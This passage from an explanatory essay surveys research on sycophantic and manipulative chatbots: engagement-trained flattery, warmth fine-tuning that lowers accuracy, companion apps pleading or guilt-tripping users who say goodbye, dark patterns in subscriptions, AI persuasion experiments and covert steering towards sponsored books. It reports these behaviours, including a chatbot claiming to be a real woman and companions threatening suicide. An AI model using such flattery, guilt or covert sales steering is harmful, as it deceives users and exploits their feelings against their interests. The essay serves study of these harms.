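| Quality of the replies | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | 13% higher |

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. The effects of agreement on their judgement were larger, and neither a warm, human-like tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply changed that judgement significantly. A company that removed the friendly tone and added an "AI" label would therefore leave these effects in place.

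Participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". So the flattery worked partly because they took it for an impartial opinion, and they were not knowingly choosing comfort over the truth. This kind of flattery is closer to manipulation than a compliment that both sides recognise as one.

The experiments have two important limits. They used a disapproving chatbot as the comparison, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as agreement, so some of the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism. They also relied on participants saying they would come back, without tracking whether they did. Still, a 13% difference after one conversation is roughly the kind of advantage that would show up in an A/B test and lead a company to choose the version that produced it.

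### The cost of training for warmth

A developer can also get more sycophancy without using any data from users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ordinary chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and the facts, then fine-tuned five models on the results. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning with questions on medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

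The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

Fine-tuning by itself can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from a lower knowledge score for the smallest, so a developer who relied on such tests would probably not notice the loss. A system prompt that asked for warmth had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

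Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from human writing, where people who are being kind often soften the truth. Large developers normally reward accuracy during training, but the researchers did not, and they say the size of the effect in deployed products is uncertain. The effect is probably most relevant to start-ups that fine-tune an existing model to be a friend and do little else to it. Such a company might choose warmth because customers like it, and end up with a chatbot that agrees with them when they are wrong.

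### Does the conclusion follow?

When companies select for engagement, their products learn to manipulate only if three things are true. The chatbot must sometimes write manipulative replies, or there is nothing to select. Those replies must do better on whatever the company measures. Nothing else in the training or the release checks can penalise them enough to cancel that advantage.

The first condition is easy to meet. The model in the simulation behaved almost entirely well at the start, and random variation in its replies was enough for training to reinforce the manipulative ones. The second depends heavily on how long the company waits before it measures the result. A plea to stay will look good if the company checks whether the user writes back within ten minutes, but it may look bad after thirty days, once users who resented it have left. Flattery is more dangerous in this respect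 because people like it and may never find out how it harmed them.

OpenAI's update shows that the third condition can hold in a deployed product, at least for flattery. The evidence for lying to users and targeting vulnerable ones comes from simulation. Neither Chai nor Meta reported how often its characters used guilt or pleading before and after training, which would show whether companion apps learn to manipulate this way. When one of these characters begs a user not to go, an outsider can't tell from the reply whether the line came from a reward model, a prompt that a designer wrote, or the novels and chat logs in the training text, where many characters plead in the same way.

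So a product can become more flattering without anyone intending it, and it could probably learn worse behavior. But ignorance is a weaker excuse now than in early 2025, when a developer could be surprised by what thumbs-up ratings rewarded. A company that now trains on those ratings without checking for flattery is ignoring a published warning from the maker of the best-known chatbot.

### What developers do about it

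OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. Meta responded by limiting what user signals could influence. Under both approaches, the company still decides how much engagement it will give up.

Methods for measuring manipulation have improved faster than the remedies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests published with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether they change what people believe or do, since frequency may not predict effect. The experiments, run in the United States, Britain and India, covered public policy, finance and health, so they don't address a companion chatbot that acts as if it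 wants company late at night. *CogManip* found that instructions stressing compliance tend to reduce the most serious tactics, which is encouraging, but the company has to choose to write those instructions.

General tests like these may also miss a tactic that a model uses only with certain users. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the model's replies to the kinds of conversation it trained on, because such behaviour would appear there. Only the company that trained the model has those conversations.

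## What do companion apps do to keep users, and is it manipulation?

Researchers can count pleas to stay, whatever their origin, because they appear on the screen. The obvious place to look is the end of a conversation. Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, as they wouldn't with a shopping app. The company then knows that the user wants to leave, and it can still send one more message.

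### How often people say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checked how common goodbyes are by searching three collections of real conversations for 60 farewell expressions, from "goodbye" to "ttyl" (talk to you later).

| Chatbot | Conversations | Share with a goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008 | 2,650 | 23.2% |
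| Flourish, a well-being companion | 20,810 | 11.5% |
| A GPT-4 companion from an earlier study of loneliness | 2,198 | 11.8% |

Most conversations therefore end without a goodbye. The share with a goodbye rose with the number of messages and passed half in the longest conversations. Longer conversations contain more text in which the search could find "bye", but the pattern also suggests that the most involved users are the most likely to say they are leaving.

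### Six ways to answer a goodbye

The researchers then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sending a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, or 1,200 in all. The abstract calls these "real farewells", although the user was simulated.

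Two coauthors read every reply and sorted the manipulative ones into six categories they had developed from the replies. Their almost perfect agreement shows that they applied the scheme consistently, but other readers might disagree about which replies are manipulative.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
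| Emotional neglect: leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond: the user owes an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out: something good is about to come | The chatbot mentions a selfie and asks if the user wants to see it | 16% |
| Coercive restraint: the user needs permission to go | The chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
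| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on, for instance (an invented example) by asking about the user's favourite film | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

The apps differed so widely that the range is more informative than any average. PolyBuzz answered 59% of goodbyes with at least one of these tactics, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5%, Chai 13.5% and Flourish 0%. The average is 37.4% without Flourish, as reported in the October 2025 version of the paper, and 31% with it. Earlier versions gave 43%, probably because they left out Chai, since the four highest rates average 43.4%.

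Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter, and it sold no premium extras at the time. It shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay, though one app can't prove that the business model makes the difference. Chai doesn't fit that explanation neatly, because its makers had published a method for training a chatbot to keep people writing, yet it had the lowest rate of the other five apps. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so some of the pleading may reflect the kind of character that users like to write.

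If people say goodbye to one of these apps about as often as they do to Flourish, a user who has one conversation a day would encounter one of these tactics about every three weeks. A user whose conversations are long enough to end in a goodbye half the time would encounter one or more a week.

### Do the tactics keep people talking?

Three experiments with American adults followed. The abstract puts the total at 3,300 people, though the three samples add up to 3,458.

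In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. The app then had them send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain farewell or one of five tactics from the audit, which excluded the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
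|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Coercive restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The last row is the source of the often-repeated claim that these tactics raise use after a goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone writes again after a plain farewell. The reply that kept users longest added 82 seconds. In it, Jessie said she wanted to tell the user one more thing before they went, and most people would ask what it was. That is a small loss of time for one person, but it gives the chatbot several more turns, and it could use another tactic in any of them.

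To find out why people stayed, De Freitas and colleagues asked them how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry people sent short retorts. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between replies because it relies on feelings people reported afterwards. People may also have to know a companion for longer than 15 minutes before they feel guilty about leaving.

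The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back, 50 for each tactic. In three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving. The person was polite in 43%, curious in 31% and hostile in 15%, and some replies fit more than one description. After Jessie grabbed one participant by the arm, the participant suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST". When Jessie said she was afraid of being alone, another participant assured her that she had been "more than enough".

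Much of what a company would record as engagement was therefore people trying to leave without being rude. Heyselaar's Dutch students had shown no special courtesy to a desktop computer, but a chatbot that protests when someone leaves evidently gets at least some people to follow more of the ordinary rules of conversation.

In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Curiosity rose from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The tactic therefore works without an established relationship, but the experiment didn't test how a plea affects someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

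### What the tactics cost the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional company's chatbot and rated their reactions from 0 to 100.

| Reply to the goodbye | Would stop using the app | Would speak badly of it | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 46 | 35 | 17 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 | 17 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 | 16 |
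| Pressure to respond | 60 | 52 | 20 |
| Emotional neglect | 70 | 62 | 31 |
| Coercive restraint | 74 | 67 | 37 |

Some participants were already resentful after the Jessie experiment. One posted a screenshot on Reddit, and others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive". One of them compared it to a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left her.

On these numbers, "I need you" is bad for business, because it kept people in the app for only 26 more seconds and made them much keener to stop using it. Yet emotional neglect and coercive restraint together account for up to a third of the manipulative replies in the audit. That share is hard to explain as careful optimisation for retention, and easier to explain if many of these replies come from characters that somebody wrote to be needy.

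The hint about one more thing had the largest effect on behaviour. People rated it as more manipulative than a plain farewell, but they did not measurably hold it against the company. If companies respond to resentment, they will drop the crude tactics and keep this one. The evidence that people don't resent it is thin, though, because they were imagining their reaction to a single exchange, and someone who hears "one more thing" every night may tire of it.

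### Selling, scoring and quarrelling

Goodbyes are a small part of what an app does. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, audited the whole experience of a new user on Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. One researcher followed a script on each app to sign up, explore the free features, subscribe, try the paid features, and cancel. The whole team annotated recordings of the sign-up stage to settle the method. For the later stages, two researchers annotated each app separately and then compared notes.

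They counted 276 dark patterns, meaning designs that benefit the designer at the user's expense by changing what users know or can choose. Of these, 87 involved misleading or missing information, 100 involved how the app presented choices, and 89 involved neither. The annotators disagreed about 23, mostly over when ordinary marketing becomes manipulative. The total is not a rate, because it depends on how many screens an app has and how closely people examine them. It also doesn't measure how users respond.

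Many of the patterns would be familiar from any mobile game. A large "subscribe" button sat beside a tiny X, or an app revealed the price of a feature only after the user had tried to use it. Others drew on the relationship:

- Paradot announced that it was creating memories and, when the researcher clicked to see them, showed an offer to upgrade.
- Replika placed the companion's avatar behind the subscription page, and the avatar reacted with pleasure when the user bought things for it.
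- Linky, Paradot and Replika scored the relationship in levels, which unlocked features such as greater "intimacy".

The researchers also told each character that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Replika's asked why they wanted to cancel "our chats", and Linky's asked why they would do such a thing. HiWaifu's tried to make them feel a little guilty and then walked away, while Paradot's sent only a picture of a blank face. These were single messages, so the examples don't show how common the behaviour is.

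Longer relationships reveal things that a scripted test can't. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romance with a chatbot as young adults, and 13 of them also shared excerpts of their chats. They discussed the material to sort it into themes and did not count how often anything happened. People who volunteer to talk about such a romance are probably unusual, and the participants chose which excerpts to share.

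Some of the 16 people in Chen and Hiniker's study described companions that did more than sulk when they said goodbye. One woman's companion repeatedly demanded that she swear she loved him. Another woman's character on Character.AI criticised her clothes, and when she tried to break up with him, he said he would kill himself. A 23-year-old's AI boyfriend "blocked" her when they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it planned this, but it earns money from the quarrel either way. Several of the 16 were in relationships with general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so this behaviour may not be confined to companion apps.

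The widest list comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group in Washington. For Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, the starting point was existing research on websites, games, robots and other technology. They collected hundreds of dark patterns, kept those that could apply to chatbots and arranged the resulting 37 in five groups:

- collecting and keeping personal data
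- misleading information
- prolonging use
- false social and emotional connection
- pressure to spend

The three authors used their own judgment to decide what belonged on the list and gave examples, but did not measure how common each pattern is. They include targeting users at vulnerable moments, though they say they have no evidence that companies do this. Another example is ChatGPT's suggestion to take a break after a long session, a feature meant to protect people. It shows a large black button to "keep chatting", while the option to stop is small text that reads "This was helpful".

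The list also includes hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce by mistake. A hallucination can harm someone badly, but few people would call it manipulation. "Dark pattern" is therefore a broader term than "manipulation", and a count of dark patterns doesn't show how many of them manipulate anyone.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers and lawyers have proposed many definitions of manipulation, and three ideas recur.

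On the bypassing account, manipulation is influence that doesn't engage people's reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a version in which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's capacity to reflect. This distinguishes manipulation from argument, but it may count too much as manipulation, since background music and a friend's smile also affect people without giving them reasons to consider.

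On the deception account, manipulating people means giving them a false picture and letting them act on it. The philosopher Robert Noggle widened this to include inappropriate emotions as well as false beliefs. On his view, making someone feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong is a kind of trickery. Without that addition, the account would not cover manipulation that works through a feeling and involves no false belief.

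On the hidden-influence account, manipulation works because its target doesn't see it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued for the importance of secrecy in a 2019 paper on online manipulation. A stricter version also requires the influence to work against the person's interest, which excludes a surprise party. But most people would call a mother manipulative if she said "don't worry about me, I'll sit here in the dark," even though she hides nothing.

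Four cases separate the accounts:

| Case | Does it bypass reason? | Does it deceive? | Is it hidden and against the person's interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guilt-laden farewell | Largely | In emotion, if not in belief | The plea is open, though its purpose may not be |
| A jealous character in a role-play the user requested | Not while it stays in the story | No | No, unless the jealousy serves the company |
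| A care robot that says it missed a patient with dementia | Yes | Yes | Hidden, but perhaps good for her |
| An app that asks for money in its character's voice | If it relies on affection | Often, about who is asking | Often |

"I need you" would be a reason to stay if a person said it and meant it, but when a chatbot says it in response to a farewell, nobody will be lonely if the user leaves. Most of the people who answered Jessie repeated that they were leaving, so Jessie's message delayed them without changing their minds. That fits the bypassing account well. It fits the deception account only if a misplaced feeling of obligation counts as being deceived. The hidden-influence account fits worst, since participants could see what Jessie was trying to do and some got angry about it. This is a weakness in the account, because a guilt trip is a standard example of manipulation.

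The jealous character looks innocent by comparison. Suppose a user asks for a possessive vampire. She knows why the character acts jealous, believes nothing false and is enjoying herself. This wouldn't count as manipulation under any of the accounts, just as it wouldn't if a novelist wrote a frightening villain.

The question becomes harder when the companion's jealousy concerns a decision outside the story. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study told her companion that her boyfriend was a "boy best friend" to avoid conflict. When she visited him, the companion sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else. Choosing a character also doesn't mean choosing everything it will do. The woman whose companion threatened suicide had picked a character from a book she didn't know, and he had seemed like a gentleman.

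The care robot's greeting is most clearly manipulation on the deception account, because "I missed you" is false and a woman with dementia may well believe it. On the stricter hidden-influence account, it is not manipulation if it comforts her. Much depends on the greeting's purpose. If it isn't meant to get her to do anything, it is a kind lie like those nurses and relatives tell. If the robot uses her affection to coax her into eating, it is influencing her for her own good, which some people will accept and others will find disrespectful. If the manufacturer uses that affection to make her beg her daughter to renew the rental contract, it is manipulation on all three accounts.

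A character can ask for money honestly. "A subscription costs $10 a month and gives me a longer memory" states what the user would be buying. "I'm scared of forgetting you, please upgrade" presents the same sale as a favour to a friend, although the company gets the money. The boundary is hard to draw, and annotators working with Rauh and colleagues disagreed about whether a character uses a dark pattern when it thanks the user for a purchase. The thanks can't influence that purchase because it has already been made, but they may encourage the user to buy again.

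The cases suggest a test that combines the accounts. A tactic is manipulative when it changes a real decision, such as whether to leave, pay or see a friend, through a feeling that the facts don't support. By this test, making users feel guilty for saying goodbye is manipulation, and so is asking for money as a favour to the character. A jealous character that the user requested is not manipulative until it starts to interfere with the user's life. The robot's greeting is deceptive and may or may not be forgivable.

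The test does not clearly settle whether the most effective tactic in the experiments, hinting at "one more thing" to say, is manipulation. The user's curiosity is misplaced if there is nothing to tell, but a language model can always produce something. A company could defend the hint as a conversation opener, but that defence is weak when the hint comes only after people say goodbye.

None of this requires an intention to manipulate, which matters because training can produce such tactics without anyone planning them. Joshi and colleagues and Rauh's team both judge a design by its effect on users, whatever its maker intended. That is sensible for deciding whether to change the design, but less helpful for assigning blame, where it matters whether the company knew.

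### The consent objection

The best defence of companion apps is that their users know all this. An adult who downloads Replika knows it is software, chooses the companion's appearance and personality, and can delete the app in seconds. People also pay for films that make them cry and stories that terrify them, and few people think they need protection from those.

Some users want the behaviour that the farewell audit counted as manipulative. Linky has a category called "Yandere", a term for obsessive and sometimes violent lovers. Taking away what people have chosen can hurt them too, as Replika's removal of its erotic features showed. The experiments with Jessie don't settle the question for users who want this behaviour, because the participants were paid to talk to a stranger and had never asked for a clingy companion.

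The usual reply is that knowing a machine has no feelings doesn't stop people from responding as if it did. One man, for example, called himself married to his Replika in a "make-believe" world. Joshi and colleagues apply this point to dark patterns, which can work even on people who know they are talking to a machine. In Chen and Hiniker's study, a 20-year-old wanted to give up the app Kindroid but was drawn back by characters that could wave and move their mouths as they talked.

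This reply is incomplete, because people can freely choose to have an involuntary response. People watching a horror film know the monster isn't real and jump anyway, but they chose to be frightened for two hours. The reply also needs to distinguish agreeing to feel something from agreeing to let a company use that feeling. The cinema doesn't use the audience's fear to keep them from leaving.

For the same reason, a user's consent when she installs a companion app doesn't cover a plea to stay when she later says goodbye, unless she asked for a character that resists when she leaves. Her goodbye is a newer decision, and the plea is meant to change it. She also can't consent to an arrangement she doesn't know about, such as free messages that run out faster during a quarrel.

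The objection therefore holds for what happens inside the fiction but mostly fails for leaving and paying. It fails completely when the user doesn't know what she is dealing with, as with the dementia patient. Joshi and colleagues describe a real case in which a Meta chatbot repeatedly assured a 76-year-old man that it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment, and gave him an address.

### Counterfeit people

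The philosopher Daniel Dennett saw a danger to society as well as to the individual user. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, he compared programs that pass for human to counterfeit money. One forged banknote does limited damage, but enough of them destroy the trust that makes money work. Dennett feared the same for trust between people, on which democracy depends. He thought warning the public would not be enough, because people can hardly help treating something that talks sensibly as if it had a mind. He wanted severe legal penalties for making or passing on counterfeit people, and technical marks that would reveal them.

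The analogy to counterfeit money works well for the Meta chatbot that said it was a real woman. It works less well for most companion apps, because they tell users that their characters are AI. But an app that discloses this can still make users feel guilty about leaving.

An analysis that doesn't depend on a false belief fits these apps better. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community grants for practical reasons. New Zealand, for example, has given legal personhood to a river. On this view, a companion app can exploit people by imitating the signals that normally mark a person, so that users feel they owe it something even if they don't believe it is conscious.

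Leibo and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. The "companionship attack vector" exploits the rules of friendship. The designer gives the chatbot a stable personality, a memory for birthdays and relatives' names, and perhaps an apparent weakness, such as a need to rest, that makes people want to look after it. The "institutional attack vector" exploits people's trust in brief dealings, for example when a scammer clones a relative's voice to ask for emergency money or a chatbot poses as a bank. This kind of scam has to convince its victim only for a few minutes, and a reliable mark of the sort Dennett wanted would defeat it. Users of a companion app already know they are talking to a machine, so the mark would give them no new information.

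They also disagree with Dennett about the remedy. They don't want to keep all machines out of the category of persons, and they would let a court hold an ownerless AI agent responsible by seizing its funds. They object to companion apps because the bond is one-sided. The user may feel that she owes her companion a proper goodbye, but the companion can't owe her anything, and the company promises very little in its place. Rauh and colleagues found that the terms of service of all five apps they studied implied that users alone were responsible for what the chatbot produced and for their own safety.

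## Does a social interface persuade and sell better?

A user who feels that she owes her companion a proper goodbye may also feel that she ought to listen when it recommends something. Suppose a company sets its chatbot to sell her a $60 pillow. The chatbot could persuade her in any of three ways:

- Better information: it lists test results, prices and reasons why this pillow beats its rivals.
- Personal tailoring: it points out that she sleeps on her side and complained of a stiff neck on Tuesday.
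- Rapport: it says that it worries when she sleeps badly, and she buys the pillow partly because she is fond of the chatbot.

Any chatbot can supply information, and one with a memory can tailor its pitch, but building rapport takes a social interface. If chatbots persuade mainly through rapport, companion apps have something valuable to offer advertisers and political campaigns. A friendly character adds little to a plain assistant if the persuasion comes mainly from information.

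### Facts and personal details

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest experiment so far, varied information and tailoring. In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. On average, these conversations moved people 9.4 points further than a control group.

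The team also measured how much various changes added to the effect.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message to read | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Picking each reply with a reward model that predicts persuasion (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
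| Giving the model personal data about the user | 0.4 |

The personal data included the person's starting opinion and their written explanation of it. Some versions added nine more facts, such as age and party. The researchers tried three ways of using the data, and none gained a full point.

Information was far more strongly linked to persuasion. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the versions tested. The researchers randomised the instruction to use facts but not the number of claims, so something else about fact-heavy replies could account for part of this link.

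Greater persuasion also came with lower accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

An earlier experiment had made tailoring look much more powerful. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024; journal version 2025), Francesco Salvi and three colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. If the chance were 50% in human debates, this would raise it to about 65%. Without the personal information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could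 easily be due to chance.

Even the higher figure is uncertain, as its margin of error runs from 26% to 161%. The 2025 study had nearly a hundred times as many participants, so its small effect is the better estimate of how much a few personal facts add to a political argument. But neither experiment gave the model personal information comparable to what a companion app has after a year, such as a user's quarrels, debts and fears.

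### Beating the experts

If information is what persuades people, an AI should have an advantage over human persuaders because it can produce information instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,923 people, who each exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader without being told which. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the debaters among them also chose the issues and had weeks to prepare.

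| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 8.2 |
| The top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The AI sent an average of 294 words almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to send 54. When the researchers made the AI's messages as short and slow as a debater's, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

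People rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human-like, but it was 4.2 points less persuasive. The same change removed two-thirds of the AI's claims, and any persuasive gain from seeming more human was too small to make up for the lost information. The result therefore doesn't show that seeming human makes an AI less persuasive.

Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening also did no better than those who relied on facts. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried telling the model to use deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen without judgement and swap personal experiences. This worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive.

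People who heard a larger share of false claims from the AI were hardly more likely to think it had lied or made things up, so listeners' reactions created little incentive for accuracy.

### Getting people to act

A seller needs people to act, and changing their opinion may not be enough. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive messages from the campaign. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

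The versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. In the second experiment, presenting facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model combine all the others. Several of those resemble sales techniques, such as getting people to plan when they will act, starting with a small commitment, or asking how they would feel if they did nothing.

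Social technique seems to matter more when the goal is to get people to act, though all eight strategies worked and the best did only modestly better than the worst. The conversations worked mainly on people who already supported the cause. If shopping works the same way, a chatbot will be better at getting someone who vaguely wants a new pillow to order one than at making them want it in the first place.

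The effects are also large when people are asked for money. In the last of their 2026 experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence.

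People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of facts about the charity from the effect of liking the messenger. Typing may also have put the canvassers at a disadvantage if they were used to talking to donors in person.

### What rapport adds

Few experiments change only a chatbot's warmth and then measure what people do. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites one in which warm and competent chatbots persuaded more people to give to charity, but that result doesn't separate the effect of warmth from that of competence. According to the paper, warmth also makes people more inclined to accept a chatbot's answer when they are very unsure of their own.

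The wider evidence is mixed. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot but did make using it seem less risky. A seller would value that, since doubts about risk stop many purchases. But in the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig's group, warmer and more human-like design did not make people entrust the chatbot with more points.

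In a first conversation, then, a friendly manner appears to persuade people much less than relevant facts do. But rapport between people takes weeks or months to grow, and a ten-minute experiment mostly measures politeness between strangers.

### Steering a shopper

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro invited 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, and told them they would receive it. The software secretly marked a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, at random. Some people used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

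Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
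| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat window made little difference, and the 4.4-point gap could be due to chance. The large increase came when the researchers told the model to sell. A conversational interface lets a company answer each customer's questions and objections as a salesperson would, but on this evidence it is not persuasive in itself.

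The models sold sponsored books partly by making the alternatives sound worse. They added caveats to unsponsored books or described them in a flat sentence or two, while their descriptions of sponsored books averaged 67 words longer. These two habits best predicted whether a reader chose a sponsored book. Tailoring the pitch to the reader also helped, which fits the difference between the two tasks, since a reader's taste is relevant to which novel she will enjoy, whereas her age has no bearing on whether a tax is fair. Because the models chose these techniques themselves, the link to sales is a correlation and may not be causal.

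Even when people had received a warning and could see the word "Sponsored", they chose the sponsored books almost as often, and the small difference could be chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the label identified the book as sponsored but did not make clear that the chatbot's arguments were part of the advertisement.

The steering may not have left participants much worse off. They could swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. The researchers took this as a sign of real conviction. But the catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the decade, so a sponsored book was probably about as good as the one it replaced, which could also explain the result. Most people in every group took the dollar, which suggests that few cared much about their choice. An assistant that steered people towards a poor insurance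 policy could do far more harm, although people might also examine a policy more carefully before buying it.

Roughly a third of people in each of the three persuasive chatbot groups kept their book, and that share fell by about 5 points when the researchers revealed the steering. In the search group, it fell by an insignificant 1.2 points. People seem to resent influence more when it comes through a conversation, which gives companies some reason to avoid being caught. But only 22% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot had noticed any bias before the researchers revealed it.

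### The fake friend dilemma

In the book experiment, the chatbot appeared to be on the shopper's side while it worked for a sponsor. In *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, Erickson (2026) uses the title phrase for situations like this, in which users trust an AI agent that appears supportive but pursues goals that conflict with their own.

The woman who sleeps badly faces a dilemma. She asks a chatbot for advice because she can't easily judge the answer herself. If she trusts it, its maker can use that trust to sell her a sponsor's pillow, but if she distrusts everything it tells her, she loses its good advice too. Checking facts won't protect her, because everything in the reply can be true. The pillow may be decent, but the reply may leave out a free remedy that would have helped her more.

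This can happen with a general assistant as easily as with a companion. Flattery makes it worse because people often mistake it for impartial opinion, as Cheng and colleagues found. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked about having lied to a girlfriend for two years about being unemployed. According to the model's reply, this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. If people can't recognise flattery in that tone, they will probably struggle to recognise a sales pitch in it too.

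The dilemma describes a conflict of interest but doesn't measure how large it is. People live with similar conflicts elsewhere, such as when a financial adviser earns a commission. The amount of harm depends on how far the company's aims differ from the user's. A subscription app that keeps customers by giving good advice has aims fairly close to theirs, while an app that earns a fee for each pillow sold does not.

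### When the advertisement comes from a companion

A commission seems worse when a friend earns it in secret. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, turns that intuition into a legal argument:

1. People talk to a companion to find comfort, understanding or intimacy, and expect it to respond in that spirit.
2. Different settings have different rules about what people may do with information. A patient tells a doctor things that the doctor may not pass to an employer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls respect for such rules "contextual integrity".
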